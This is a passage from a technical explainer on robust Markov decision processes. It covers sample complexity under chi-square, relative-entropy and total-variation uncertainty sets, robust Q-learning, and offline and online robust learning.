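A chi-square ball has the opposite effect because it greatly magnifies small probabilities. The adversary can raise an outcome's probability from p to about p + √(δp). With δ = 1, it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01. The standard error of p estimated from N samples is about √(p/N), or 0.01/√N in this example. The standard error of √(δp) is about √δ/(2√N), or 0.5/√N, which is 50 times as large. To estimate the adversary's probability as precisely as the original one, the planner would need about 2,500 times as many samples.

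Relative-entropy balls also magnify rare outcomes and exclude any outcome missing from the sample, so earlier upper bounds contained a factor of 1/p at every radius. Wang and colleagues proved that this factor disappears when the radius δ is below both p and (1 − γ)². Robust planning then needs no more samples than ordinary planning, up to constants and logarithms.

At the other extreme, when the radius δ is at least log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability, the adversary can send the process to any possible next state with certainty. The planner then only has to find out which transitions are possible, not their exact probabilities, which takes about SA/p samples however small ε is. If p is 0.05, this happens at a radius of 3.0, and 90 samples of a state-action pair have a 99% chance of including an outcome of that probability. Between the two extremes, the upper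 and lower bounds still differ by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) or (1 − γ)/p, whichever is larger.

For the average reward, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes that the optimal sample size for sa-rectangular total variation sets with a generative model grows in proportion to SA/ε². The optimal sample size is still unknown for other distances and for sets that link different rows.

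### Robust Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table of scores for state-action pairs and does not estimate a transition kernel. After each observed transition, it moves one score a little toward r(s, a) + γV(s′). This works because, over many transitions from the same state-action pair, V(s′) averages to the expected value of the next state.

The robust version needs the worst expected value over a ball, which is not an average. If the planner applies the relative-entropy formula to a single observed next state s′, the estimated distribution and every other distribution in the ball put all their probability on that state. The formula then returns V(s′), and the algorithm learns the ordinary, non-robust values. Contamination sets avoid this problem because their worst case is a weighted sum of an ordinary average and the lowest value, so one observation per update is enough.

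Liu and co-authors proposed a solution for relative entropy in 2022. Each update draws a random number of samples and compares the worst-case value computed from all of them with the average of the values computed from each half. Large samples are rare, but the algorithm gives them more weight, so the errors cancel on average. Another approach averages a fixed number of samples and accepts a small bias.

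The guarantees for these methods were weak at first. The bounds that Wang and colleagues list contain a factor that fell from 1/p⁶ to 1/p³ and then to 1/p. For p = 0.05, these factors are 64 million, 8,000 and 20. The last bound still grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁵, whereas the best bounds for methods that estimate the kernel grow with the fourth or third power of 1/(1 − γ).

### Learning from old records and from experience

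A planner who has only past records cannot ask for more samples of a rarely used action. If the machine's log contains 100 periods of running and four of maintenance, none of which ended in a breakdown, the estimated breakdown chance of *maintain* is zero. Offline methods correct for this by subtracting from each score a penalty that grows as the number of observations, n, falls. A typical penalty is proportional to 1/√n, so it would be five times as large for *maintain* as for *run*. Blanchet and co-authors call the combination of this penalty with a worst-case kernel "double pessimism", since the penalty guards against too little data and the worst-case kernel guards against a change in the system. The records need only cover the states and actions that a good robust policy would meet under the kernels in the set.

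Learning by acting in the real system raises a harder problem. Suppose the adversary can send the machine to the burned-down state, but no fire happens while the owner is learning. The owner then never finds out what to do after a fire. In 2024 Lu and co-authors proved that this problem makes efficient learning impossible in general for total variation sets. They made it possible by assuming that the worst state has a value of zero. If rewards are non-negative, no action in such a state can then earn anything, so the planner has nothing to learn there.
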